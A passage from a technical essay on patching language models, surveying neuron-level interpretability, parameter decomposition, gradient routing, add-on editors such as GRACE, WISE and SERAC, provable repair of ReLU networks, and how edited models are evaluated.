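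Tigges and colleagues also tried removing neurons by keeping only the strongest 7.8 per cent of activations in the chosen experts for each token and setting the rest to zero. This raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. The result is encouraging for patching, because if a neuron hardly matters when it is weakly active, editing its column should have little effect on most tokens, much as patching an instruction has no effect on runs that never reach it.

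However, the neurons that matter change from one token to the next, so the experiment doesn't identify any that a patcher could delete permanently. It also provides little evidence about what happens when someone rewrites a neuron on the tokens where it is strongly active.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep if its error was allowed to rise by 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, whose models run all their neurons on every token, the share needed per token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number needed per token rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has so many more neurons.

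*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do, which gives less reason to replace neurons with other units. The case for using neurons as units of description is now fairly strong, but this doesn't show that they can be patched separately.

### One job that serves many behaviours

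*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, published by Anthropic, 2026) looks at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1 per cent of the time.

Their first example shows why this isn't enough for a patcher. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model towards the word "John", both in answers about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in answers about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron has one easily described effect, but two unrelated answers depend on it. Someone who rewrote its column to stop the model from naming the password cracker would probably weaken the answer about the Gospel too.

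A library routine for printing text is similar. It does one thing, and every part of the program that prints something calls it. But a patcher can often list the calls to a routine, while nobody can list every prompt that activates a neuron.

This kind of sharing may explain why Output Vector Editing did so much damage to other texts that use the same words. If the neurons it rewrote promote particular words wherever those words are needed, changing the neurons' columns would affect all those texts.

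The reverse problem is that one behaviour may depend on many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that a model usually keeps answering a factual question correctly until someone alters many neurons. Most of those neurons represent ideas related to the fact, so a person can follow how the model recalls it. But the patcher then has to change a whole group of neurons, and each one probably has other uses.

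Fine-tuning adds to this sharing. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared fine-tuned models with the originals and found that the new behaviours reused functions that neurons had acquired in earlier training. Removing a recently added behaviour may therefore require changing neurons that the model already used before fine-tuning. Steering a model through the same neurons while it runs worked about as well as methods that need training. Steering makes good use of a part with a known effect, but it doesn't require that part to be separate from everything else.

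Even neurons without superposition would share the running vector. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that models avoid superposition among their feed-forward neurons, where it would cause too much noise, but use it in the running vector, where they have more need to save space. On this view, distinct neurons write overlapping things to the running vector.

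One result may be connections that look important but do nothing useful. A strong implicit weight, of the kind Olah described, can connect a neuron in one layer to a feature in a later one only because their directions overlap. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such weights interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Some connect parts that are never active together in real text. A patcher who reads the weights to find what depends on a neuron would wrongly count these connections as dependencies.

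### Splitting a matrix into components

Another approach is to stop treating neurons as the parts and search for better ones. Parameter decomposition takes a trained network and splits its matrices into components. The version in Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which they call VPD, writes each matrix as a sum of columns multiplied by rows:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

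Each product has the same form as a ROME edit. The row v determines which inputs the component responds to, and the column u determines what it adds to the output. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, so they don't have to be at right angles to one another.

A matrix has endless decompositions of this form, most of them meaningless. VPD trains the components to meet four requirements:

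- Together they add up to the original matrix. An extra term holds any remainder, and training keeps it small.
- The model needs as few of them as possible for any one token.
- Removing any combination of the components it doesn't need, wholly or partly, leaves the output almost unchanged.
- Each component is needed on as little of the data as possible.

The third requirement is close to the test for a separate part, and it is stricter than checking that components can be removed together. If two components push the output in opposite directions and cancel out, removing both changes nothing, so a careless method would mark both as unnecessary even though removing either one alone changes the answer. To guard against this, VPD uses a second network to estimate which components each token needs. An adversary then searches for the most damaging way to remove the others, and training adjusts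 the components to reduce that damage.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, which they had trained themselves. VPD split 24 matrices into 38,912 components, of which about 10,000 had any effect. The model needed an average of 205 of those 10,000, or about 2 per cent, to process a token.

These components account for much, but not all, of what the model does. The original model's prediction error was 2.71. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the components that each token supposedly needed, the error rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff they used. This is a bigger loss than it looks, because the original model had already reached that level of error after 8 to 12 per cent of its training.

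The adversary found worse failures when it searched for longer. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage as KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Removing certain combinations of supposedly unnecessary components therefore completely changes the model's output.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that a patcher is unlikely to choose the worst of so many combinations by chance, and that demanding perfect robustness might rule out decompositions that are good enough in practice. This defence is reasonable for a single small edit but weaker for a long series of edits, where removals combine in ways nobody planned.

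In one of their case studies, the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547 after the text "< u , v". Removing one component lowers this to 0.158, removing a different one lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. With both removed, the model favours other closing marks, such as a round bracket. It still seems to detect that a bracket is open, but not which kind.

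In the same study, Bushnaq and colleagues removed a group of attention components from the full model, and the probability of the angle bracket fell to 0.015. When they removed the same group from a stripped-down version that ran only the components judged necessary, the probability stayed close to 1. A patcher who had tested the removal only in the stripped-down version would have wrongly concluded that it was harmless.

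### A hand edit to the emoticons

Bushnaq and colleagues also used a component to edit the model. They wanted it to complete every emoticon as a surprised face by predicting "o" after the colon. Changing the prediction after every colon would not have worked, because most colons aren't part of emoticons. They found several components in one W₂ matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere, and chose one to rewrite.

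Let uvᵀ be that component, and let d be the direction, of length one, that raises the score of "o". They left the row v alone and replaced the column u with −αd, where α sets the strength of the edit. For any input x to the matrix, the output then changes by

−(vᵀx)(u + αd)

The edit has a minus sign because vᵀx is negative on emoticons, so subtracting pushes the output towards "o". If vᵀx is zero, nothing changes. As with ROME, the edit alters the output for each unrelated input in proportion to that input's overlap with one row, but here the row comes from the decomposition and already has a recognisable function.

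The hand edit worked, but ordinary training usually did better. Bushnaq and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, which are small additions to a matrix, to produce the same behaviour in the same place without changing other predictions. An adapter trained on 947 examples disturbed other predictions less than the hand edit did, both within 20 tokens of an emoticon and across the rest of the data. One trained on ten examples disturbed them less than the hand edit near emoticons but more elsewhere.

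The comparison slightly understates the component's value, because Bushnaq and colleagues used it to choose the adapters' training examples. But they picked a task for which the model had a few dedicated components, and they call the example cherry-picked. Most behaviours a patcher cares about will be less neatly confined to a few components. The hand edit also required decomposing the network first, which is a lot of work for one correction, though a patcher could reuse the decomposition for others.

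### Components in larger models

VPD evaluates its components partly by the model's final output, so the training signal must pass back through all the later layers. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that this makes VPD hard to use on deep models. Their method, ASPD, checks each component against the output of the matrix it belongs to. It also learns features that describe the running vector and pairs each with one component, which is switched on only when that feature is active.

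The largest model they worked on is Qwen3 8B, which has about eight billion weights, but they decomposed only one of its attention matrices, into 36,864 components. The largest model they decomposed throughout is GPT-2 small, where they split all 72 matrices into 442,368 components in total.

To test whether the components were separate, Cao and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder they had trained independently to choose a feature of a matrix's output. They removed the components that affected that feature most, between one and 50 at a time. They divided the change in the chosen feature by the change in all the others, and compared this ratio with the ratio from removing the same number of random components. A score of 1 in the table means the chosen components did no better than random ones.

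| | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder, a related method | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

ASPD's components clearly allow more targeted removals than random components do. VPD may have scored poorly partly because Cao and colleagues ran it on single matrices, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues designed it to decompose a whole model.

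The scores before the comparison with random removals are much less impressive. ASPD scored 0.053 on Qwen3 8B, so the chosen feature changed by about a twentieth as much as the others did. This is presumably because small changes in thousands of other features add up, but it still means the edit did not leave the other features alone. The test also covered only the features just after the edited matrix. It did not measure whether the model's answers to unrelated questions stayed the same, which a patcher needs to know.

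### Training a network with few connections

All these methods look for boundaries in networks that weren't designed to have them. A developer can instead build them in. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by training models in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the running vector, so the model is less able to spread one concept over many places.

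The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when they froze every unit outside the circuit at its average activation. A circuit is a set of neurons and other small units, and the weights that connect them. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

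The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records which kind it is. An attention head later finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Removing the units in such circuits badly damages the model's performance on the task, and keeping only those units preserves it.

These two tests show that the circuit does the task, but not that it does nothing else. For patching, the number of connections to the rest of the network is more relevant. The four main units in the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections in total, and the circuit uses nine of them. An edit to those units might have side effects through the other 32, which are few enough for a person to check one by one, much like the callers of a function. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of entries, so there is no comparably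 short list to check.

Single weights are also easier to understand in weight-sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, and that this is not true of ordinary models. One difficulty is that a single weight in an ordinary model can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

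The separation greatly reduces capability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They describe the models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

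### Reserving weights for chosen knowledge

Gradient routing tries to gather one kind of knowledge in a known part of the network, which is a much smaller goal than making the whole network readable. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues let the developer decide which weights each training example may change. Training normally uses an example's gradients to adjust every weight. Here the developer multiplies some of those gradients by zero so that, for instance, text about viruses changes only one region of the network. Deleting that region after training should remove most of what the model learned about viruses.

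The developer does not have to label every relevant example. Once a region specialises in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject also activates it, so the region tends to absorb that knowledge too. Cloud and colleagues found that routing only a limited part of the data could still confine an ability to its region.

Anthropic's selective gradient masking is a variant of this method, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues presented in *Beyond Data Filtering* in December 2025. They reserved some neurons and attention heads in each layer for the knowledge they planned to remove. Training then treated three kinds of text differently:

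1. Text labelled as belonging to the unwanted subject changed only the reserved weights.
2. Text labelled as ordinary ran through the model with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the network learned to work without them.
3. Unlabelled text trained the whole network as usual.

Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove one language from a bilingual model and biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, it removed the unwanted knowledge with less loss of other knowledge than leaving the labelled text out of training did. Relearning the removed biology took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after RMU, a method that tries to suppress knowledge in a finished model. This is the strongest evidence that the knowledge had been in the part they deleted. It is consistent with an experiment in which Boglioni and colleagues found that removal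 resisted attack when they knew exactly which weights had learned each fact.

The separation itself makes the model less capable. The shared weights cannot learn from text labelled as biology, even where it contains useful chemistry. The model also loses capacity when the developer deletes the reserved neurons and attention heads. The developer has to choose the subject before training begins, so the method suits a foreseeable hazard but not a mistake that users discover after release. The tests so far used small models, so it is uncertain how cleanly the method would separate knowledge in a large one.

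Only whoever trains the model can apply sparse training, gradient routing or selective gradient masking. Someone who downloads ordinary weights can't change which examples updated which neurons. If the developer reserved a region, a downloader could use it only if the developer left it in place and documented its location.

Gao and colleagues offer one possible way round this for models that already exist. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and used small converters, called bridges, to translate between the two models' activations at every layer. The sparse model serves as a readable stand-in for the original. The results are preliminary, and the boundaries between parts are in the sparse model, so a patcher who found a fault there would still have to work out which of the original model's weights to change.

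## Adding a detour to a network

A patcher can leave a network's weights alone and add a component that handles only chosen inputs. This detour resembles a trampoline because the correction sits outside the original, which should otherwise run as before. But a program jumps to a trampoline exactly when execution reaches a particular address. A transformer runs every layer on every prompt, so it has no equivalent address reached only by questions about Kazakhstan's capital. A detour instead needs a trigger that fires when a prompt is similar enough to the corrected one. The trigger can fire on prompts that need no correction and fail to fire on paraphrases of the corrected prompt.

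### One neuron per mistake

*Transformer-Patcher* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) corrects each mistake by adding a neuron to the last feed-forward block. If the model generates text, each wrong token gets its own neuron. The neuron has a row k, a column v and a constant b, and it calculates k·q + b from the block's input vector q. If the result is positive, the neuron adds a multiple of v to the running vector. Otherwise it adds nothing or almost nothing. Because this block is the last, no later layer can undo the correction.

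The neuron is trained to produce the right answer, to activate on the mistake, and to stay inactive on 40,000 stored inputs from other examples. Huang and colleagues made about 140 edits in a row to a question-answering model with 139 million weights. The edited model kept 99.7 per cent of its accuracy on its training questions, but only 6.9 per cent when they trained the neurons without the stored inputs. Using the stored inputs also made the neurons miss more paraphrases, and generalisation fell from 94 to 82 per cent.

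The trigger needs so many examples because its condition, k·q + b > 0, holds for everything on one side of a flat boundary, however far away. A neuron can therefore fire on inputs that look nothing like the mistake. The stored inputs move the boundary to a safer position, but they protect only inputs that resemble them. Someone who downloads a model without its training data would have to find a good substitute for that data.

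In a longer test, the original model made 2,766 mistakes on a set of questions, but Huang and colleagues needed only 2,308 edits, so some of the added neurons must have also fixed later mistakes. At the end, 97 per cent of the edits still held, and the model kept about 95 per cent of its accuracy on new questions. The researchers suggest using the neurons as quick repairs, then fine-tuning the model on the accumulated mistakes and deleting the neurons.

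### A radius around each correction

A trigger can also cover a limited area. GRACE, which Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, present, keeps a list of corrections beside one layer of the model. Each entry has three parts:

- a key, which here is the activation that entered the layer when the model made the mistake
- a value, which is a vector trained to produce the right answer
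- a radius, which sets how close another activation must come to trigger the entry

For each new prompt, GRACE finds the nearest key. If the distance is less than that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise the layer runs as usual. In models that write text, GRACE does this only at the last token of the prompt.

Suppose activations have just two numbers, and a patcher has corrected "The capital of Kazakhstan is" to "Astana". The key is (3, 4) and the radius is 1. Two other prompts then arrive:

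| Prompt | Activation | Distance from the key | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which city is Kazakhstan's capital?" | (4.2, 4.9) | √(1.2² + 0.9²) = 1.5 | Outside the radius, so the old answer remains |
| "The capital of Uzbekistan is" | (2.7, 3.6) | √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 | Inside the radius, so the model says "Astana" |

No radius works for both prompts, because any radius large enough to include the paraphrase also includes the statement about Uzbekistan. The numbers are invented, but the arrangement is plausible, since the two statements differ by one word and end in the same token, while the paraphrase ends in a question mark.

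GRACE has rules for repairing such errors. If a new correction lies close to an existing key and has the same answer, GRACE enlarges the old radius. If the answers differ, it adds a new key and sets both radii to half the distance between the keys. Correcting the Uzbekistan prompt to "Tashkent" would therefore give both keys a radius of 0.25. The paraphrase would still be outside and need its own entry, so the patcher would end up with two entries for one fact and a third for a fact the model already knew.

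GRACE worked well on a 60-million-weight version of T5, where 1,000 edits needed only 137 entries. It did much worse when Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested it on Llama 2 7B with short questions in *WISE*. After 1,000 edits, it scored 93 per cent on the edited questions and left the unrelated answers unchanged, but it scored only 8 per cent on paraphrases. It generalised poorly at all the starting radii tested, from 1 to 500.

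Wang and colleagues blame the last token's activation, which is a poor guide to the meaning of the whole prompt in a model that writes from left to right, and the radii, which shrink rapidly as keys with different answers crowd together. Both problems would make GRACE fire too rarely, but they may not be the whole explanation. After a single edit, the score on paraphrases was 36 per cent, the same as the unedited model's. If GRACE had simply kept missing paraphrases, the score should have stayed near 36. Its fall to 8 suggests that many paraphrases triggered an entry belonging to another question.

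Even when the detour triggers correctly, it supplies only the stored answer. In an example from Hartvigsen and colleagues, an edit changes the model's answer about the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID, but its answer about the second-to-last pandemic stays the same.

### A second copy of a layer

Wang and colleagues' own method, WISE, copies the matrix W₂ from one of the later layers and edits only the copy. For each input, it measures the difference between the copy's output and the original's. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the model uses the copy's output; otherwise, it uses the original's. The threshold is the smallest difference that any edited prompt produced during editing.

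The trigger in WISE discards any change below the threshold, so inputs that the edits disturb only slightly get exactly the original output. Training pushes the change above 20 for edited prompts and below 5 for unrelated text, which makes the two easier to separate. After 1,000 edits to Llama 2 7B, WISE scored 77 per cent on the edited questions and 72 per cent on paraphrases, and unrelated answers stayed the same. Without the training for the trigger, the share of unrelated answers that stayed the same fell to 72 per cent.

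However, the edits still share one matrix and can interfere with each other. The score on edited questions was 98 per cent after one edit and had fallen by about a fifth after a thousand. WISE limits this interference by training different groups of edits on different random selections of the copy's weights, then merging the results.

A patcher can also keep several copies and use whichever responds to a question most differently from the original. This adds another decision that can go wrong. After 3,000 edits, WISE picked the right copy only about 60 per cent of the time, because the questions were similar and several copies responded to them. Training each new copy not to respond to a sample of earlier edits raised this to nearly 88 per cent.

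### Keeping the correction as text

The remaining designs store corrections as ordinary text. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes SERAC, which leaves the original model unchanged and adds two smaller ones. The first, a scope classifier, estimates the probability that each stored correction applies to a new question. If the highest probability is at least one half, the second model answers using the question and the corresponding correction. Otherwise the original model answers.

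The second model can infer simple consequences of a stored correction. In slides presenting the method, Mitchell and colleagues store the correction that Lionel Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain, as he did at the time. The second model then answers "No" when asked whether Messi is at Barça. Adding more corrections only lengthens the list, so their order does not matter.

The hard part is again deciding when the detour should trigger. Another example in the slides is a correction that names Boris Johnson as the British prime minister. It should affect the answer to "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" but not to "Who is the UK deputy PM?" or a question about where Johnson went to university. Matching words doesn't help separate these questions, because all three share words with the correction.

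Mitchell and colleagues measured both kinds of error. In question answering, the classifier recognised 98.5 per cent of simple rewordings but only 85.5 per cent of questions whose answers had to be reasoned out from the correction. In fact-checking, it rightly ignored 99.3 per cent of unrelated claims but only 70.6 per cent of claims that resembled a correction but could not be settled by it. For example, one correction described American football results from 1995 to 2018, and the similar claim covered them only to 2017.

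SERAC loses accuracy when its trigger fires too often, because the second model is small and was right at most 12 per cent of the time on questions outside the scope of any correction. When a correction did apply, the second model was right about 99 per cent of the time, even on the harder questions, so most of SERAC's errors on those came from the trigger.

Retrieving facts into the prompt removes the need for a second model. The system searches its stored facts for one that fits the question and adds it before the question, and the original model answers. Mitchell and colleagues tried this with the same classifier and a version of T5 with 770 million weights. It succeeded on 49 per cent of in-scope questions, compared with 99 per cent for SERAC. That T5 model had been trained to answer questions from memory, which may be why it used the added text so poorly.

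Newer models are much better at using their prompts, which may help explain why retrieval did so well in the comparison by Ren and colleagues. A wrong entry also tends to do less harm with retrieval. GRACE replaces a layer's output whenever its trigger fires, whereas a capable model can often ignore an irrelevant sentence about Kazakhstan in its prompt. Missed corrections are no easier to fix with retrieval, since a correction that the search doesn't find has no effect.

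### Memory and time

The costs below come from different models and tasks, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| Design | Added memory | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer-Patcher | One neuron per wrong token; the model grew by 4.5 per cent over 2,308 edits | About 19 seconds to make each edit in question answering |
| GRACE | Two vectors and a radius per entry; 137 entries added 0.35 per cent to T5 | Answers took 1.32 times as long |
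| WISE, one copy | 0.64 per cent more weights, however many edits | Answers took about 3 per cent longer |
| SERAC | About 0.5 gigabytes for the two extra models, plus 3 kilobytes per edit | 92 milliseconds instead of 87 when no correction applied, and 31 when one did |
| Retrieval into the prompt | The text of the facts | A search for every question, and a longer prompt to process |

SERAC was faster on corrected questions because its second model was much smaller than the original. In fact-checking, the original was also small and the classifier was more elaborate, so the time rose from 7 to 19 milliseconds. GRACE's slowdown stayed the same up to about 4,500 entries because the hardware can compare a prompt with all the keys at once.

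A trampoline adds almost no time to runs that never reach its jump, but these triggers must check every prompt, including the great majority that need no correction. The added time is still small in most of these designs, so trigger errors usually matter more.

### A guarantee for chosen inputs

None of the designs so far can guarantee which prompts will trigger the detour. Stronger guarantees are possible for networks that use ReLU, the function that sets negative numbers to zero. Such a network divides its possible inputs into linear regions. The same neurons are active throughout each region, so the output there is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

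Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) show in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* why these networks are still hard to repair. Their example has a single input, with region boundaries at 0 and 1. Changing one weight from 1 to 2 makes the output steeper in the last region, but it also moves the boundary at 1 to 0.5. Every weight before a ReLU can have both effects, so the output at a given input can change abruptly as a weight changes.

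Their solution keeps two copies of the network to separate the two effects. The first copy never changes and determines which neurons are active. The second uses that pattern to calculate the output. If the patcher changes one layer of the second copy, the boundaries stay where they are and the output changes in proportion to the change in that layer.

In the example, the output is −0.5 at the input 0.5, and −1 at the input 1.5. The patcher wants the first output to be between −1 and −0.8, and the second between −0.2 and 0. If a, b and c are the changes to three of the weights, the new outputs are

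−0.5 − 0.5a and −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c

Setting a to 0.6, b to about 1.13 and c to 0 gives −0.8 and −0.2, which meets both requirements with the smallest total change. Linear programming, a standard method for problems of this form, either finds the smallest change or proves that no change to that layer would work.

The guarantee covers every input that the patcher lists. For ReLU networks, it can also cover all the points on a line or a flat surface, such as every amount of fog between a clear picture and a foggy one, because checking certain key points is enough. The repair can still change the network's output on other inputs, since they also pass through the changed layer.

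### A patch for one linear region

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, come closest to a trampoline. Their method, REASSURE, adds a small patch network whose output is zero except in and just around the faulty region:

1. Run the network on the faulty input and record which neurons are active. Each neuron supplies one inequality, and together the inequalities define the region.
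2. Find the smallest linear correction, p, that makes the output acceptable everywhere in the region.
3. Build a support network, g, that equals 1 inside the region and falls to 0 across a narrow margin outside it.
4. Use g to switch p on and off, and add the result to the original output.

Fu and Li's example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. With σ standing for ReLU, the output is

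σ(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + σ(2x₁ − x₂)

and should be between 0 and 2. At (0.9, 0.9) it is 1.7 + 0.9 = 2.6. Both neurons are active there, and wherever they are, the output simplifies to 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. This region has four corners, where the output is 0, 2, 3 and 1.5.

Multiplying the output by two thirds changes its values at the corners to 0, 1.33, 2 and 1, so the correction p is minus one third of the original output. (Fu and Li print −½x₁ − ½x₂ instead, which fixes the upper limit but lowers the output to −0.3 at one corner.) A linear function reaches its highest and lowest values at corners, so checking these four covers the whole region. The output at (0.9, 0.9) becomes 1.73.

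The switch in step 4 is also made of ReLUs:

σ(p + Kg − K) − σ(−p + Kg − K)

K is a constant at least as large as the maximum absolute value of p. Inside the region, g is 1 and the expression reduces to σ(p) − σ(−p), which equals p. Beyond the margin, g is 0 and both brackets are zero or negative, so the patch adds nothing. The correction fades out across the margin. Fu and Li prove that if the margin is narrow enough, the patch never makes a correct neighbouring region incorrect.

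REASSURE has a precise trigger because it calculates whether an input is in a region rather than judging similarity. This is much like checking whether an executable has reached a particular address.

### How large the repaired networks were

Fu and Li's clearest success was repairing a network that advises pilots how to avoid a collision, which has three inputs and about 3,000 weights. REASSURE repaired all 87 faulty regions in about 2.5 seconds, adding an average of 66 parameters for each, and the 79 correct regions they tested all stayed correct. They also repaired a network that recognizes handwritten digits, with 784 inputs and two layers of 256 neurons.

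The largest network was an image classifier with about 60 million parameters. A patch starting from its raw pixels would have needed roughly 500 million new parameters for each region, so Fu and Li started from a late layer, which reduced this to about 500,000. After 50 repairs, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 83.1 to 81.3 per cent. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method also fixed all 50 pictures, but accuracy fell to 68.9 per cent. However, starting from a late layer weakens REASSURE's guarantee, because the patch is still local among that layer's activations but not necessarily among pictures.

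A later paper, *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023), reports that REASSURE kept its guarantee but made the network perform significantly worse inside the regions it repaired. The paper's own method can handle conditional requirements, which REASSURE cannot, but its basic guarantee covers only the samples used for the repair. An output can be within the permitted range and still be poor, so a patcher has to test the repaired region as well as everything outside it.

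### What one region covers in a language model

When someone reports that a language model gets Kazakhstan's capital wrong, the complaint covers every wording of the question, in any conversation. A linear region covers far fewer inputs. In a ReLU language model with 32 layers of 16,384 neurons, the feed-forward blocks alone would define a ten-token prompt's region with more than five million inequalities. Replacing one word would almost certainly change which neurons are active, and so put the prompt in a different region. The original region might contain no other real prompt, only vectors that don't correspond to any text.

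REASSURE's proof does not apply to most current language models as a whole, because they don't have exact linear regions. Many use smooth functions in place of ReLU, and attention multiplies activations together, so the output is not a weighted sum of the inputs even over a small area.

A patcher could apply the method only to the last few layers, if those layers were suitable, as Fu and Li did with the image classifier. One region might then cover several wordings that produce similar activations. But this has the same problem as GRACE, though the regions have flat sides instead of round ones. The proof would guarantee the right output for every activation inside the region, but it would not guarantee that the activation for "Which city is Kazakhstan's capital?" falls inside it or that the activation for "The capital of Uzbekistan is" falls outside it.

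## Testing, distributing and undoing a weight edit

A solver can sometimes prove that a patch to a small function in an executable changed only what was intended. Nobody can prove that an edit to a large language model changed one fact and nothing else, so the patcher has to test the edited model by asking it questions. It makes sense to start with the edited fact, then check facts that depend on it, and then look for changes everywhere else.

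### Letting the model finish its own answer

In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Sun and colleagues edited language models to correct their wrong answers to questions, then scored the results in two ways. One edit was meant to make a model answer "Horacio Coppola" when asked whom Grete Stern married.

Researchers usually score an edited model's answer one token at a time and supply the correct earlier tokens, which is called teacher forcing. If each name were a single token, the model would first have to predict "Horacio". Whatever it predicted, the test would then supply "Horacio" before the model predicted the next token, so one mistake could not lead to another. The test also cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one and gives credit for partial matches.

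The table shows the scores, in percent, for single edits of Llama 3 8B as Yang and colleagues removed these kinds of help one after another. Each row keeps the changes in the rows above it. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning.

| Scoring | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5 | 96.5 | 100 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
| Instructions added before the question | 93.0 | 90.7 | 93.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
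| Model continues from its own words | 85.1 | 78.6 | 80.0 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| Another model judges the answer | 78.3 | 70.4 | 75.1 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| Model decides when to stop | 55.6 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 10.8 | 0 |

Supplying the earlier words had hidden a loss of 8 points for ROME and 38 for GRACE. Cutting the answer off had hidden an even larger loss for every method except GRACE, whose score was already close to zero. Adding instructions to the prompt had already lowered GRACE's score sharply, probably because the instructions moved the activation outside the radius of the stored key.

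The cut-off matters because edited models often give the right answer and then keep generating text. One answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st", then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". Another named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating the name. A reader would still learn the right name from the second answer, so the strictest score probably understates how often an edit conveys the new fact, but few people would want to release a model that answers like this.

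In the paper's best-known result, success falls from about 96 per cent in earlier tests to 38.5 per cent in realistic ones. The lower figure is an average over six methods on Llama 2 7B, including GRACE at 1.2 per cent, WISE at 21.6, ROME at 58.5 and FT-M at 61.1. After 1,000 edits in a row, ROME and MEMIT scored at most 0.2 per cent on any of the three models tested, which fits the collapse that Ren and colleagues found.

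Teacher forcing affects other results too. Jeong and colleagues used it to measure KLOD's 99.7 per cent success rate, though they also report tests without it. Hakimi and colleagues used it to find 6,831 candidates for passages that OLMo-7B had memorised. Only 634 passed when the model had to write the passage unaided, although part of that drop came from a stricter similarity threshold.

A patcher should test an edited model with the kind of prompts users will send, let it write until it stops, and read some of the answers in full.

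### Facts that should change too

Changing one fact usually makes others out of date. If a footballer moves to a club abroad, the player's league and country of residence also change. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. The problem is similar to changing a function and then having to update the code that calls it, except that someone editing a model has no list of the facts that depend on the edited one.

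Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests six kinds of related fact. They illustrate the six kinds with a false edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| What the test covers | What the edited model should do |
|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Name Prince as a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe |
| Facts about the new answer | Include Carminowe's profession among those of Prince's siblings |
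| Facts that lead to the subject | Name Carminowe as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records |
| Other names for the subject | Give the same answer for Prince Roger Nelson |
| Other correct answers | Still name Tyka Nelson as a sibling |
| Other facts about the subject | Still name the same mother |

The tests include only edits that worked, and only questions about facts the model could already recall. This is a fair way to isolate the problem, because a model can't name the profession of Prince's new sibling if it had no information about him before the edit. The model generates up to 20 tokens, and an answer counts as correct if the right name appears anywhere in them.

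Average scores for ROME, MEMIT and MEND ranged from 38 to 66 per cent. Nearly all edits carried over to other names for the subject, with every score at least 86.8 per cent. Scores were much lower on the logical consequences of an edit, where ROME scored only 26.5 per cent with GPT-2 XL.

Edits to well-known subjects failed most often on logical consequences. On GPT-J, ROME got 53.8 per cent of these right for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5 per cent for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because popular subjects are connected to many more facts. Correcting a capital city may therefore be harder than it appears from a test on obscure people.

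Cohen and colleagues also classified 200 of ROME's failures on the language model LLaMA. The model gave its old answer in only about a fifth of them. In the rest, it produced a wrong name, unrelated text or a statement that the answer was unknown. A patcher who searches only for the old answer will miss most of these failures.

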